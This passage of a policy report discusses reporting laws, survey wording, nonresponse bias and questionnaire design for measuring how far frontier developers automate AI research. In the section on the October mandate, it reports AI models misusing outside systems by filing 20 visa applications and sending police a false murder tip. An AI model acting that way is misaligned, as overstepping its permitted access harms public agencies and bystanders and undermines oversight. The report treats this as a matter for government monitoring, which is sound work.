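| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
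| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Of the laws already in force, California's comes closest to requiring regular reports on internal deployment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. It defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, crimes committed by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control. The developer writes the summary, chooses what to assess and can propose its own timetable, so two companies could both comply and send documents with nothing in common.

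The duty was once wider. According to the California Assembly's analysis, late amendments removed the internal assessments from public disclosure, made the summaries confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The ban on false statements is narrow as well. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's own safety framework, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A false figure for the share of code that AI writes would be covered only if it related to one of those subjects. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

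A developer on the standard schedule should have filed at least three internal-use summaries by now, but it is not publicly known whether any have arrived. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a secure portal for submitting them but gives no count. The annual report that the office must publish from January 2027 will not include this information, because it covers incidents and not the summaries.

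Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would clarify it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to file anything yet. The penalties in the table come from BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill, which also requires large developers to pay the cost of running the system.

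The New York version has one clear advantage for survey design. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act. The department already regulates banks and insurers, which routinely file standard returns, and it could try to turn the quarterly summary into a standard form with common definitions. California's Office of Emergency Services can only make rules that let it accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of its own.

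California may catch up. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, announced recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing, and transparency about automated AI research. The recommendations would also give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. To enforce such a cap, the state would have to measure automation, which would require much better data than the present summaries provide. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and argues that the state must do more to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

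In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Signatories send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a detailed report on each model they put on the market. These reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many the office has received.

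Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Each request must include its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could send identical requests to every developer and compare the replies, which would effectively be a survey. But each question would have to relate to compliance, so a question about the general pace of AI research would be hard to justify.

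### What these laws miss inside the company

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared these laws and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that all of them could, to some degree, fail to cover a model used only by its developer.

Part of the problem is how the laws define their terms. In California and New York, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so the transparency reports that developers must publish on deployment don't cover models that stay inside the company. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of staff, the number of chips, or how much the company relies on the output. The EU AI Act applies to an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think this probably covers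 most internal deployment. They also think the Act's research exemption is too narrow to cover models that speed up commercial AI development, though nobody has tested this in court. But the code requires detailed reports only when a model goes on the market.

Timing is another weakness, because a company releases a product in versions but can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and let it direct other models. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and adjusts daily throughout February. By March it might be much more capable, even though the developer judged each change too small to disclose. A survey can avoid this problem by asking for totals over the whole quarter, such as chip-hours, and for the model's state on a fixed date, so that the developer doesn't have to decide which changes matter.

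The hardest problem is that officials need to know a company's training compute, and sometimes how it uses its models, to establish that a law applies to it, but they usually can't demand these facts until they have established that. Under the federal bill, the Energy Department could require code, training data and even model weights, but Kwon and Casper observe that it could do so only from developers it knew about. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate in the state and renew it every two years. The resulting register will identify the developers but not their internal models.

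Section 705 of the Defense Production Act largely avoids this circularity, because BIS doesn't have to prove that a company has crossed a threshold before surveying it. It can send a short form to every firm that might plausibly be a frontier developer and ask which of them are. The Act is old and fits AI awkwardly in other ways, but here it works better than the laws written for AI.

Kwon and Casper also point out that both states receive summaries without the test results behind them and cannot check whether a summary matches what happens inside the company. Part 702 at least lets BIS inspect books and records, though BIS would need staff who understood them.

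### The October mandate and the bills in Congress

On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Ten days later, Anthropic told the government that its models had misused outside systems. One had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, none of which the department processed. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up to handle such matters, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI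 reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the requirement applies to all AI companies, but that the task force did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

The task force's statement cites no statute. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but that would not bind a company that hadn't signed it. The statement also doesn't define an incident, specify what a report should contain, or set a deadline more exact than "immediately". Without a law behind it, the mandate is closer to a request. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that in November the task force encouraged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, which gives developers an incentive to report.

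The government does have informal leverage. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the administration's arrangements for reviewing new models as a de facto licensing system, run under an unpublished framework. A developer that wants approval for its next release has good reason to answer questions. This leverage is weakest over models that the developer never intends to release. But the task force could get firmer powers through one of its co-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, who also chairs the FTC and could propose a section 6(b) order to the leading developers.

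Several bills would give the government clearer authority. The FRONTIER Act's confidential reports on the risks of internal use come closest to a survey, and they would go to the Commerce Department, which already has a system for compulsory questionnaires. The MONITOR Act's licensing regime would give the government more leverage, because a developer that left questions blank could lose its approval, but it centres on release rather than internal use. The Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to hand over materials on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover models that stay in the developer's custody.

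A federal law could also displace the state reports, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state summaries with an equally vague federal report, officials would be no better informed.

None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They could then add a clause that lets Commerce set the questions by rule, send them to any company that might be a frontier developer, and inspect the records behind the answers.

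## Writing questions that every firm reads the same way

An agency that can compel firms to answer must still write questions that mean the same thing to every firm. The US Census Bureau has spent three years working on one yes-or-no question about AI. In November 2025 its published rate of AI use rose by more than two thirds, mostly because the Bureau had changed a few words in the question.

### The Census Bureau changes its question

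The bureau's Annual Business Survey had already measured firms' use of AI between 2016 and 2018. In September 2023 the bureau added an AI question to its fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Six panels of about 200,000 businesses each take turns receiving the survey, so each business gets it every 12 weeks. The question asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and gave examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. Firms could answer yes, no or "do not know". *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3.7% said yes in the first round.

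The bureau had tested the question that summer. Most interviewees understood it, but many were unsure what counted as AI, so the online form linked to a definition (roughly, software that does tasks normally requiring human intelligence). Bonney and colleagues, most of them Census Bureau economists, warned that firms might leave out trivial uses or not know about AI built into software they had bought. They thought the results were still useful because the answers would reflect direct, significant use.

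The phrase about producing goods or services excluded much more than trivial uses. When the bureau interviewed firms again in 2025, some thought the question did not apply to them, and others answered no even though they used AI in hiring, accounting or research. Surveys of workers found that 35% to 40% used AI in their jobs, when the bureau's rate for firms was only 5% to 7%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) notes that several early papers cited the low rate as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through firms.

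In November 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase with "any of its business functions". Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compared the surveys before and after the change and found that the rate was 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one.

Real growth can explain little of that jump. The two surveys were eight weeks apart, because a government shutdown had cancelled the three rounds in between. Under the old wording, the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or about 0.6 points every eight weeks. The bureau also added a long supplement of AI questions on the day it changed the wording. This slightly complicates the comparison, because the supplement may have prompted firms to think harder about what they used. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultancy Kent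 Applied, shows the national rate falling from 18.9% to 17.5% in the first round after the supplement ended, though this could be chance or a difference between panels.

### What the break cost

The U.S. Census Bureau started a new series because the old and new rates measure different things. If the two series were joined, adoption among firms with at least 250 employees would appear to rise from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, and readers would conclude that large companies had taken up AI extremely quickly. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the two series with a gap between them and labels them not comparable.

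The change made the previous two years of data incomparable with later data. Nobody can say how many firms used AI in any business function in 2024, and nobody could calculate a year's growth on the new basis until November 2026. Multiplying the old figures by a constant would not recover the missing years, because the change affected industries differently. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. An analyst would have to multiply the old rate by about 1.5 in the first industry and 2.6 in the second, and assume that these ratios held in earlier years.

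The new series then lasted only 48 weeks. In the collection that began on 19 October 2026, the bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", to comply with the White House's September executive order. It also replaced the examples, so firms now read about "virtual SI agents for customer service". The rate was 24.6% in the last round before the change, 24.2% in the next, and 25.0% in the one after, which covered the two weeks to 1 November and is the latest in Kent Applied's table. The rate had been climbing by about half a point a round since July, so both later figures are a little under a point below that trend. The odd new term or the new examples may have confused some firms, or growth may have slowed. Because the bureau changed the term and the examples together, the results can't separate their effects.

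### The European survey

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. Firms are given a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition, image recognition and the generation of written language, rather than a question about AI in general. They report whether they use any of the eight for any business purpose, and for which purposes. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes, 23% for accounting and 21% for production. Production, which the original American question was about, is therefore one of the less common uses.

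The St. Louis Fed researchers used this survey to estimate what the American rate would have been under a broader question. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production, and countries that rank high on one measure tend to rank high on the other. In early 2025, about 7% of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services. If the European relationship held in the United States, about 34% would have been using AI for some purpose, roughly the same as in the Netherlands. By October the narrow rate had reached 10%, which implied a broad rate of 45%. A month later the bureau asked the broader question, and 17% of firms reported using AI.

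The new wording closed only 7 points of the 35-point gap between 10% and 45%. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but leaving them out of the American figures as well makes little difference. The researchers think the more likely cause is the American survey's single general question. A manager who sees "image recognition" on a list may remember the camera that checks parts on the assembly line, but answer no to a question about "AI". The researchers point out that the Census Bureau found higher rates in its two AI supplements, which listed more technologies and more business functions.

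This is plausible, but the supplements are weaker evidence than they look. In the first, the bureau asked about the previous six months, while the main question covers two weeks, and the longer period alone would raise the rate. The prediction may also be too high. European firms could report marketing and production separately. An American firm that used AI only in marketing had nowhere else to report it, and may have interpreted "producing goods or services" broadly enough to include it. If enough firms did this, the American 7% already included some of the broader use, and multiplying it by five would count that use again.

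Another source suggests the bureau's rate is still too low. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026, when the bureau's rate was about 24%. Payment records include subscriptions that the person filling in the survey forgot, but they also include ones nobody used in the two weeks the survey covers, and the businesses in such data may not be typical.

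### Counting firms or counting workers

The answer also depends on whether the survey counts firms or workers. Suppose an economy has 100 firms, 99 with 10 employees each and one with 1,010. If only the big firm uses AI, 1% of firms use it, but just over half of all workers work for a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are also the most likely to use AI.

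Allen compares surveys taken late in 2025:

| Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses of all sizes (Census Bureau) | The firm used AI in some business function | 18% of firms |
| Individuals | They used generative AI at work | 41% of workers |
| Business executives | The firm had adopted AI | 78% of workers are at such firms |

These figures are compatible because most firms are tiny but most workers are at larger ones, and someone can work at a company that uses AI without using it personally. Even within one survey, weighting by workers instead of firms makes a large difference. Citing a Census Bureau paper, *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article in The Culled Criterion, a news site that uses AI to write its articles, reports that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

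A firm's answers also depend on who responds. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Executives may know more about their companies than whoever receives the Census Bureau's email, but Allen suggests that they may also feel pressure to say they use AI.

How a survey treats "do not know" answers also affects the measured rate of AI use. In the last round before the October rewording, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses said they used AI and 63.0% said they did not. The other 9.4% presumably answered "do not know", and excluding them would raise the sector's rate to 30.5%.

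A survey of frontier developers raises the same problem. Suppose that five developers use 100, 40, 30, 20 and 10 million chip-hours on research, and that AI runs 60% of the largest developer's research and 10% of everyone else's. The average of the five developers' percentages is 20%, but AI runs 70 million of the industry's 200 million research chip-hours, or 35%. An official would want the first figure to study the typical company and the second to study the pace of AI progress. If each firm reports the chip-hours of research that AI ran and its total research chip-hours, instead of a percentage, officials can calculate either figure.

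### A procedure for a large survey

An agency should first write a definition that covers what counts, what does not, and borderline cases, and print it beside the question instead of putting it behind a link. It should also ask about separate ideas in separate questions. In its first AI supplement, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms to tick the AI applications they used from a single list of 17. After testing, it replaced the list with one question about techniques and another about business functions, according to its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025).

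The next step is cognitive interviews, in which respondents answer the draft questions and explain how they understood them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) has good prompts for this. Interviewers ask respondents to restate the question in their own words, then to say what they included, what they left out, which records they would look at, and what period they had in mind. The bureau planned two rounds of up to 15 interviews so that it could fix problems found in the first round and test the fixes in the second. At 45 minutes each, 30 interviews would take 22.5 hours of respondents' time, a small burden compared with the harm of a break in the survey's time series.

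The U.S. Census Bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request*, the plan for those interviews, gave priority to companies that had already reported using AI and added a small number that had not. But the firms that misread the old question were among those that had answered no, so a test of wording needs many firms that answered no. A small sample can also miss rarer problems. If one firm in ten misreads a question, the chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen firms will do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. With 30 firms it is 96%.

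Interviews reveal that firms misread a question, but too few people take part to show how much the misreading moves the result. For this the agency needs a split sample. It sends the old wording to a random half of the firms and the new wording to the other half, in the same fortnight, so that the wording is the only systematic difference between them. The Census Bureau gets about 20,000 replies a round. If the true rates were 10% and 17%, the typical error in the measured difference would be about

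√(0.10 × 0.90/10,000 + 0.17 × 0.83/10,000) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point, slightly more once the bureau weighted the answers. A single round would therefore have measured a seven-point effect well. But a split sample can't reveal which wording is closer to the truth. The agency still needs the interviews for that, or an outside check such as payment records.

The agency should then run both wordings in parallel for several rounds before it drops the old one. In twelve weeks, the Census Bureau would have surveyed all six panels once and collected enough answers to calculate a separate conversion factor for each industry. Analysts could have used those factors to make the earlier figures roughly comparable with the new ones. Instead, the bureau moved everyone to the new wording at once, and the shutdown had already removed the rounds just before the change. Running both wordings takes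 longer and makes each published figure less precise for a while, because only half the sample answers each version. That seems worthwhile to keep two years of data usable.

The form should also print the first and last day of the period it covers, because managers who fill it in on different days would otherwise count "the last two weeks" from different dates. The 2023 question, as Bonney and colleagues record it, had a place for exact dates. The length of the period matters too, because a firm that uses AI once a quarter would answer yes if asked about the last six months but usually no if asked about the last two weeks.

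The form should specify what kind of person must answer it. Some people who tested the 2023 question worked in accounts and did not know their company's technical plans. About one respondent in ten still answered "do not know" in late 2025. A voluntary email survey can do little about this, but a compulsory survey can require the company to name a qualified respondent and say who else supplied figures.

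### When there are only five developers

A split sample is useless with five respondents. In the example above, suppose the agency divided the five firms into a group of two and a group of three and sent both groups the same wording. If the largest developer were in the group of two, that group would average 35% and the other 10%. The 25-point difference would come entirely from how the firms were divided.

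The agency can test its definitions on many cases, even with few firms. It could write 40 short descriptions of events in an AI laboratory, such as an agent restarting a crashed experiment overnight, and separately ask engineers at each developer how they would report each one. Where the engineers disagree, the definition needs another sentence to cover that case. Because the cases are invented, the agency can show the results to all five companies without revealing anyone's secrets.

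Each developer should then apply the draft definition to its own logs for the previous quarter and tell the agency which activities it counted and which it left out. This would reveal problems that interviews would miss. For example, an agent may work under the login of the researcher who started it, so the logs attribute all its work to that person. If one company gives its agents separate logins and another does not, the first will report a high figure and the second a figure near zero in answer to the same question. The agency would have to ask the second company to start labelling its agents' work before the survey could begin.

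The engineers know far more than the officials, and their employers may prefer a definition that understates automation. Officials should therefore write the final text themselves and be wary of any exclusion that only one company wants. They will also need clearance for the testing if it counts as collecting information from the public. The Census Bureau has a standing approval for testing questionnaires, and an agency that plans to survey developers should get one too.

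Logs could let an agency change a question in a small survey of developers without breaking the series, provided that the rules require companies to keep the relevant records for several years. A developer that has kept its logs can apply a new definition to earlier quarters and recalculate its answers. The Census Bureau could not ask firms in November 2025 whether they had used AI in accounting in March 2024, because few would have remembered. The agency can also ask all the developers to answer both the old and new questions during the changeover, because the order of the questions doesn't affect a calculation from logs.

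### Rewriting one question

Suppose an official's first draft is "Do you use AI in research?" Every frontier developer would answer yes, this quarter and every quarter after it. A version that could distinguish between them might read:

> For 1 January to 31 March 2027 (UTC), how many H100-equivalent chip-hours did your company's research runs use:
>
> (a) in total?
>
> (b) in runs that an AI agent launched and no person had approved beforehand?
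>
> A research run is any job that trains, changes or tests an AI model, on chips you own or rent. Leave out the large training runs you list elsewhere on this form, and any computing that serves customers. An agent launched a run if it gave the command that started the run, or wrote a script that did, whichever login it used. A person approved a run if they saw its settings, alone or in a list, and accepted them before it began. General permission to run experiments is not approval. Include subsidiaries. For runs that cross the start or end date, count only the hours inside the period. Enter 0 if there were none, and "not recorded" if you cannot tell. The person who manages your research chips should answer and name the logs used.

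The official has replaced "do you use" with two amounts, so the answer can rise or fall, and officials can work out the share themselves. The number of chip-hours is also the same whether a company tests a thousand variations in one large job or in a thousand small jobs, while a count of experiments would differ.

The revised question replaces "AI" with an AI agent that launches a run. This excludes ordinary software that has started jobs on a timetable for decades, and researchers who ask a chatbot for advice and then launch the run by hand. Those uses may matter, but each needs its own question. The sentence about logins addresses the problem found in the log test.

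Engineers can now go through a list of jobs and tell which ones count as "research". The official leaves out the largest training runs because a single one can use more computing time than all the other jobs combined. If a developer's agents launched 10 million of its 40 million chip-hours of experiments without approval, the share would be 25%. Adding a 40-million-hour training run that people had launched would halve the share to 12.5%, even though the experiments were the same.

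The definition of approval affects the answer most. Suppose agents gave the command to start runs that used 26 million of the 40 million chip-hours, and researchers had reviewed and accepted the settings for 16 million of those. A developer that read the question as "launched by AI" would report 65%, while one with the same logs that read it as "launched by AI without approval" would report 25%. That gap is far larger than the one the Census Bureau created by changing its wording.

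The dates, the rule about runs that cross them and the mention of subsidiaries keep companies from interpreting smaller details differently. Separating zero from "not recorded" prevents a company with poor records from looking like one with no automation.

Under this wording, a run still counts as approved whether a researcher studied it for ten minutes or accepted it at a glance in a list of 200. Requiring "careful approval" would let each company decide what "careful" means. It would be better to add a second question about something the logs record, such as how many runs each person approved in a day.

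## Getting complete answers from every firm

Most firms don't reply to the Census Bureau's voluntary fortnightly survey. Bonney and colleagues report that about 16% of the roughly 200,000 businesses contacted in each round answered between September 2023 and February 2024. The bureau first contacts firms by letter or email, then only by email, and firms that ignore the messages face no consequences.

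The bureau compensates for missing replies by weighting the ones it receives. If it contacts 1,000 small restaurants in Ohio and 160 reply, each reply counts for 6.25 restaurants, so that small Ohio restaurants carry the right weight in the national figure. The method works if the restaurants that replied use AI about as often as those that didn't, but the bureau can't confirm this from the replies alone. An owner who answers online surveys may well be more likely to use AI than one who never opens the email.

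### How much a missing answer matters

Let *r* be the share of firms that respond, *R* the average answer among them, and *N* the average that the other firms would have given. The true average is *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*. An agency that knows only *R* is therefore wrong by

bias = *R* − [*rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*] = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*)

which is the nonresponse share times the difference between respondents and nonrespondents.

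At the end of February 2024 the bureau estimated that 5.4% of firms were using AI, but 84% of the firms surveyed hadn't answered. If 8% of those firms were using AI, the estimate was too low by 0.84 × 2.6, or about 2.2 percentage points. Without any assumption about them, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 1% (if none used AI) to 85% (if all did). The estimate is useful only because it is reasonable to think that firms that didn't answer behave like similar firms that did.

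### Compulsory and voluntary versions of the same survey

The clearest evidence on compulsion comes from households. In 2002 Congress asked whether the Census Bureau's American Community Survey could become voluntary. *Meeting 21st Century Demographic Data Needs* (Griffin, Raglin and colleagues, 2003) reports the test that followed, in which the bureau wrote to about 138,000 addresses in March and April 2003. The letters presented the survey as compulsory to a quarter of the addresses and as voluntary to the rest.

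Among the households the bureau reached, 57.3% mailed back the form after the usual compulsory letter and 38.8% after the standard voluntary one. The rate was 34.8% for a letter that said more directly that nobody had to answer, according to the Pew Research Center.

Interviewers then phoned the households that hadn't replied and visited a third of those that still hadn't responded, which recovered most of the loss. The final response rate, weighted to account for the households not visited, was about 93% under the voluntary rules, compared with nearly 98% under compulsory rules a year earlier. But a visit cost about ten times as much as collecting a form by mail or phone. To complete the same 2.2 million interviews a year, the bureau would have had to contact 3.7 million addresses instead of 3 million, and its annual costs would have risen from $155 million to at least $214 million.

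Compulsion did not make the forms any fuller. Households that took part answered over 94% of the required questions under either rule.

The comparison of letters is sound, because the bureau sent them in the same months to similar sets of addresses. The evidence on phone calls and visits is weaker, because interviewers treated the survey as voluntary for everyone in 2003, so the only compulsory results for comparison were from 2002. Some of the difference may have other causes, since even the compulsory letter did about two points worse in 2003 than in 2002. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparison of the American Community Survey Voluntary Versus Mandatory Estimates* therefore states that the test was not a randomised experiment.

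Canada made the same change nationwide. In 2006 its long census form was compulsory and went to one household in five, and about 94% answered. In 2010, after Statistics Canada had already run its field tests for another compulsory form, the government made the long form voluntary. The agency sent the 2011 version to one household in three to make up for lower response. *Evaluating Data Quality in a Large Voluntary Survey* (Post, 2013) gives the weighted response rate as 77%. The unweighted rate was 68.6%, according to an answer that DIGRS (2014), a Canadian statistics blog, gave to a user's question. The weighted rate is higher because Statistics Canada concentrated its follow-up on a sample of the households that hadn't replied, and weighted those that then answered to represent the others.

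By the simple response rate, Canada collected forms from about 23% of households in 2011, up from 19% in 2006. The larger 2011 sample was less reliable because the nonresponse share had risen from 6% to 23%. With that increase, the same difference between respondents and nonrespondents would produce nearly four times the bias. When the long form became compulsory again in 2016, the response rate was 97.8%, according to Statistics Canada's *More than a century of censuses in Canada* (2019).

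Statistics Canada could measure some of the 2011 bias because the short form had remained compulsory. It knew who lived in the households that refused the long form, and could often look up their 2006 answers. Weighting worked well for the national totals but badly for some groups. After weighting, the 2011 survey overcounted people born in Canada by only 0.3%, but people born in the Philippines by 8.1%. The bias tended to be worse in municipalities with lower response, and the agency withheld data for a significant share of municipalities, mostly small and rural ones. Post adds that the agency could not have repeated the check after another voluntary survey in 2016, because it would have had no compulsory long-form answers from 2011 to compare with.

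Large companies, unlike households, have lawyers who read official letters. Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that distributes the Census Bureau's data, lists three compulsory business surveys for 2026, including the Annual Business Survey. That survey has been slow to inform research on AI. When Bonney and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the latest comprehensive studies of firms' AI use still relied on its answers for 2016 to 2018. A compulsory survey can be faster when only five or six developers have to answer, since one official can follow up with all of them.

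### Data centres that did not report

A legal duty to report is not enough to get complete answers without enforcement. A 2023 European Union directive required data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report, according to the European Commission. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024. About 770 data centres reported, roughly 36% of the more than 2,000 that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

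No Czech data centre reported, and in Ireland only about one in six did. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a cleaner internet, knew of no consequences for data centres that didn't report. According to EUDCA, the industry's European association, the deadline also applied in countries that hadn't yet written the directive into national law. Those countries probably had nobody to enforce it.

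The directive's reporting rules also mixed compulsory and optional items. Operators could leave out data on their computing equipment in 2024. In 2025 they had to include it, but only for machines installed after 6 June 2024. The two years' totals would therefore cover different machines, and neither would cover all of them.

The institute's title doesn't account for nonresponse, because the 87% can describe only the data centres that reported. If every facility used the same amount of energy, the renewable share for all eligible data centres could be anywhere between 31% and 95%. Facilities differ greatly in size, and if the largest ones reported, the real range is narrower. Operators with good figures had more reason to report, so the 87% is more likely too high than too low. The error could matter because the Commission plans to use the scheme's data to prepare minimum performance standards.

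American officials know less. After abandoning its survey of cryptocurrency miners in 2024, the Energy Information Administration moved more slowly on data centres. In March the EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies in these areas and asked each about at least one of its data centres. The agency's administrator told two senators that the pilots were a necessary step towards a compulsory national survey.

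On 27 November the EIA proposed an annual form for about 1,400 data centres of at least one megawatt, to begin in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that the notice did not state whether answering would be compulsory, and found no published results from the pilots. Eight months after the pilots began, the public still didn't know how many of the 196 companies had replied.

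The Public Utility Commission of Texas asked data-centre companies how much water and electricity they used. By June, 28 companies had answered, covering 92 facilities. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that this was less than a third of the companies surveyed, though it was unclear how many forms the commission had sent. One legislator said that bad data would produce a bad study.

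### Replies without answers

A company can return the form on time and still not provide the information. In January 2024, the same month it surveyed AI developers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also surveyed companies to find out how many older-generation chips, the cheap and plentiful kind in cars and medical devices, came from Chinese factories. Selected companies had to take part, according to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

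The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received data from 97 companies that put chips into their products, with nearly $3 trillion in combined revenue. Of these, 44% could not determine whether their products contained any chips from Chinese-owned factories, 38% reported some, and 17% could confirm that there were none. BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* explains why so many could not tell. Many companies bought chips through distributors or inside finished components, and some suppliers refused to disclose the contents because they considered them proprietary. The firm that designs a chip often hires another to make it, and the chip frequently does not show who made it. The companies faced the threat of prosecution, but they could not supply records they had never held.

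An AI developer should have fewer gaps of this kind, because most of what an official would ask about happens on systems it controls. The likely exceptions are computing rented through intermediaries and work done by contractors.

Open-ended questions produce another kind of empty reply. In February 2025 the G7 countries launched a voluntary framework under which organisations that build or use advanced AI publish answers to 39 questions about how they manage risk. By late November, 24 organisations had responded. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents.

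The questions caused much of this. Many were about whether an organisation did a certain thing, so it could say yes and describe a policy without giving a number. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The respondents also ranged from model developers to telephone companies and consultancies, so some of the variety was inevitable. But the developers' reports weren't reliably better. Some developers relied on documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework submitted a report.

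Bogen and colleagues recommend mixing structured and open questions, adding quantitative measures, and having organisations answer within the report even if that means copying text from elsewhere. In a compulsory survey, the regulator can go further and reject links as answers, since the company can change the linked page later. The regulator should also define what counts as a complete form before the first deadline. It could reject blank numerical fields and require each description of a safeguard to include the date the company began using it.

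### When one developer refuses

Suppose five developers hold 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the industry's compute, and an official wants to know how much of the total goes to research. The developer with 25% refuses to answer. The other four hold 75% of the industry's compute and together spend 60% of that on research, which is 45% of the industry's total.

The industry figure must lie between 45%, if the missing developer spends nothing on research, and 45% + 25% = 70%, if it spends everything on research. An agency that leaves it out and publishes 60% assumes that the developer spends the same share on research as the others. If the developer actually spends 40%, the industry figure is 55%, and the formula gives an error of 0.25 × (60 − 40) = 5 points.

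The width of the range equals the missing company's share of compute. The range would be 35 points wide if the largest developer refused and 8 points wide if the smallest did, although four of the five would have answered in either case. The agency should therefore report the response rate by share of compute as well as by number of firms. To do this, it needs to estimate the missing company's compute, perhaps from an earlier return or from the companies that rent it chips.

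Officials can narrow the range by making assumptions, as long as they state them. If the developer reported 50% last quarter, and no company's share has ever moved by more than 10 points in a quarter, its share is probably between 40% and 60%, which would put the industry figure between 55% and 60%. But a company may refuse to answer because its share has changed a great deal, so the agency should publish the wide range alongside the narrow one.

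Officials can also use the range to judge how urgently they need the missing answer. If they had planned to act once research passed 40% of compute, they could act without the missing answer, because even the lowest possible figure is above that. They would need it if the threshold were 50%.

### From reminder to penalty

The American Community Survey's procedure is a good model. The Census Bureau sends an advance letter, the form, a reminder card and a second form, offers help by phone, and calls households whose forms are incomplete. Interviewers start phoning and visiting the households that haven't replied only after these steps. Because there are only a handful of developers, an agency can do all of this for every company.

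A timetable could keep the 30 days to answer and 14 days to correct an incomplete form that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024:

| Day | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Before the quarter ends | Confirms who will answer, who will stand in, and which executive will sign |
| 0 | Sends the form |
| 15 | Phones to ask which items are causing trouble |
| 25 | Sends a written reminder to the respondent and the executive |
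| 30 | Deadline: checks the form for blanks and sums that don't add up |
| 31 | Sends the chief executive and the company's lawyers a list of what is missing, with 14 days to supply it |
| 38 | Offers to send an official to complete the missing items with the company's staff |
| 45 | Issues a subpoena for the missing answers and the records behind them |
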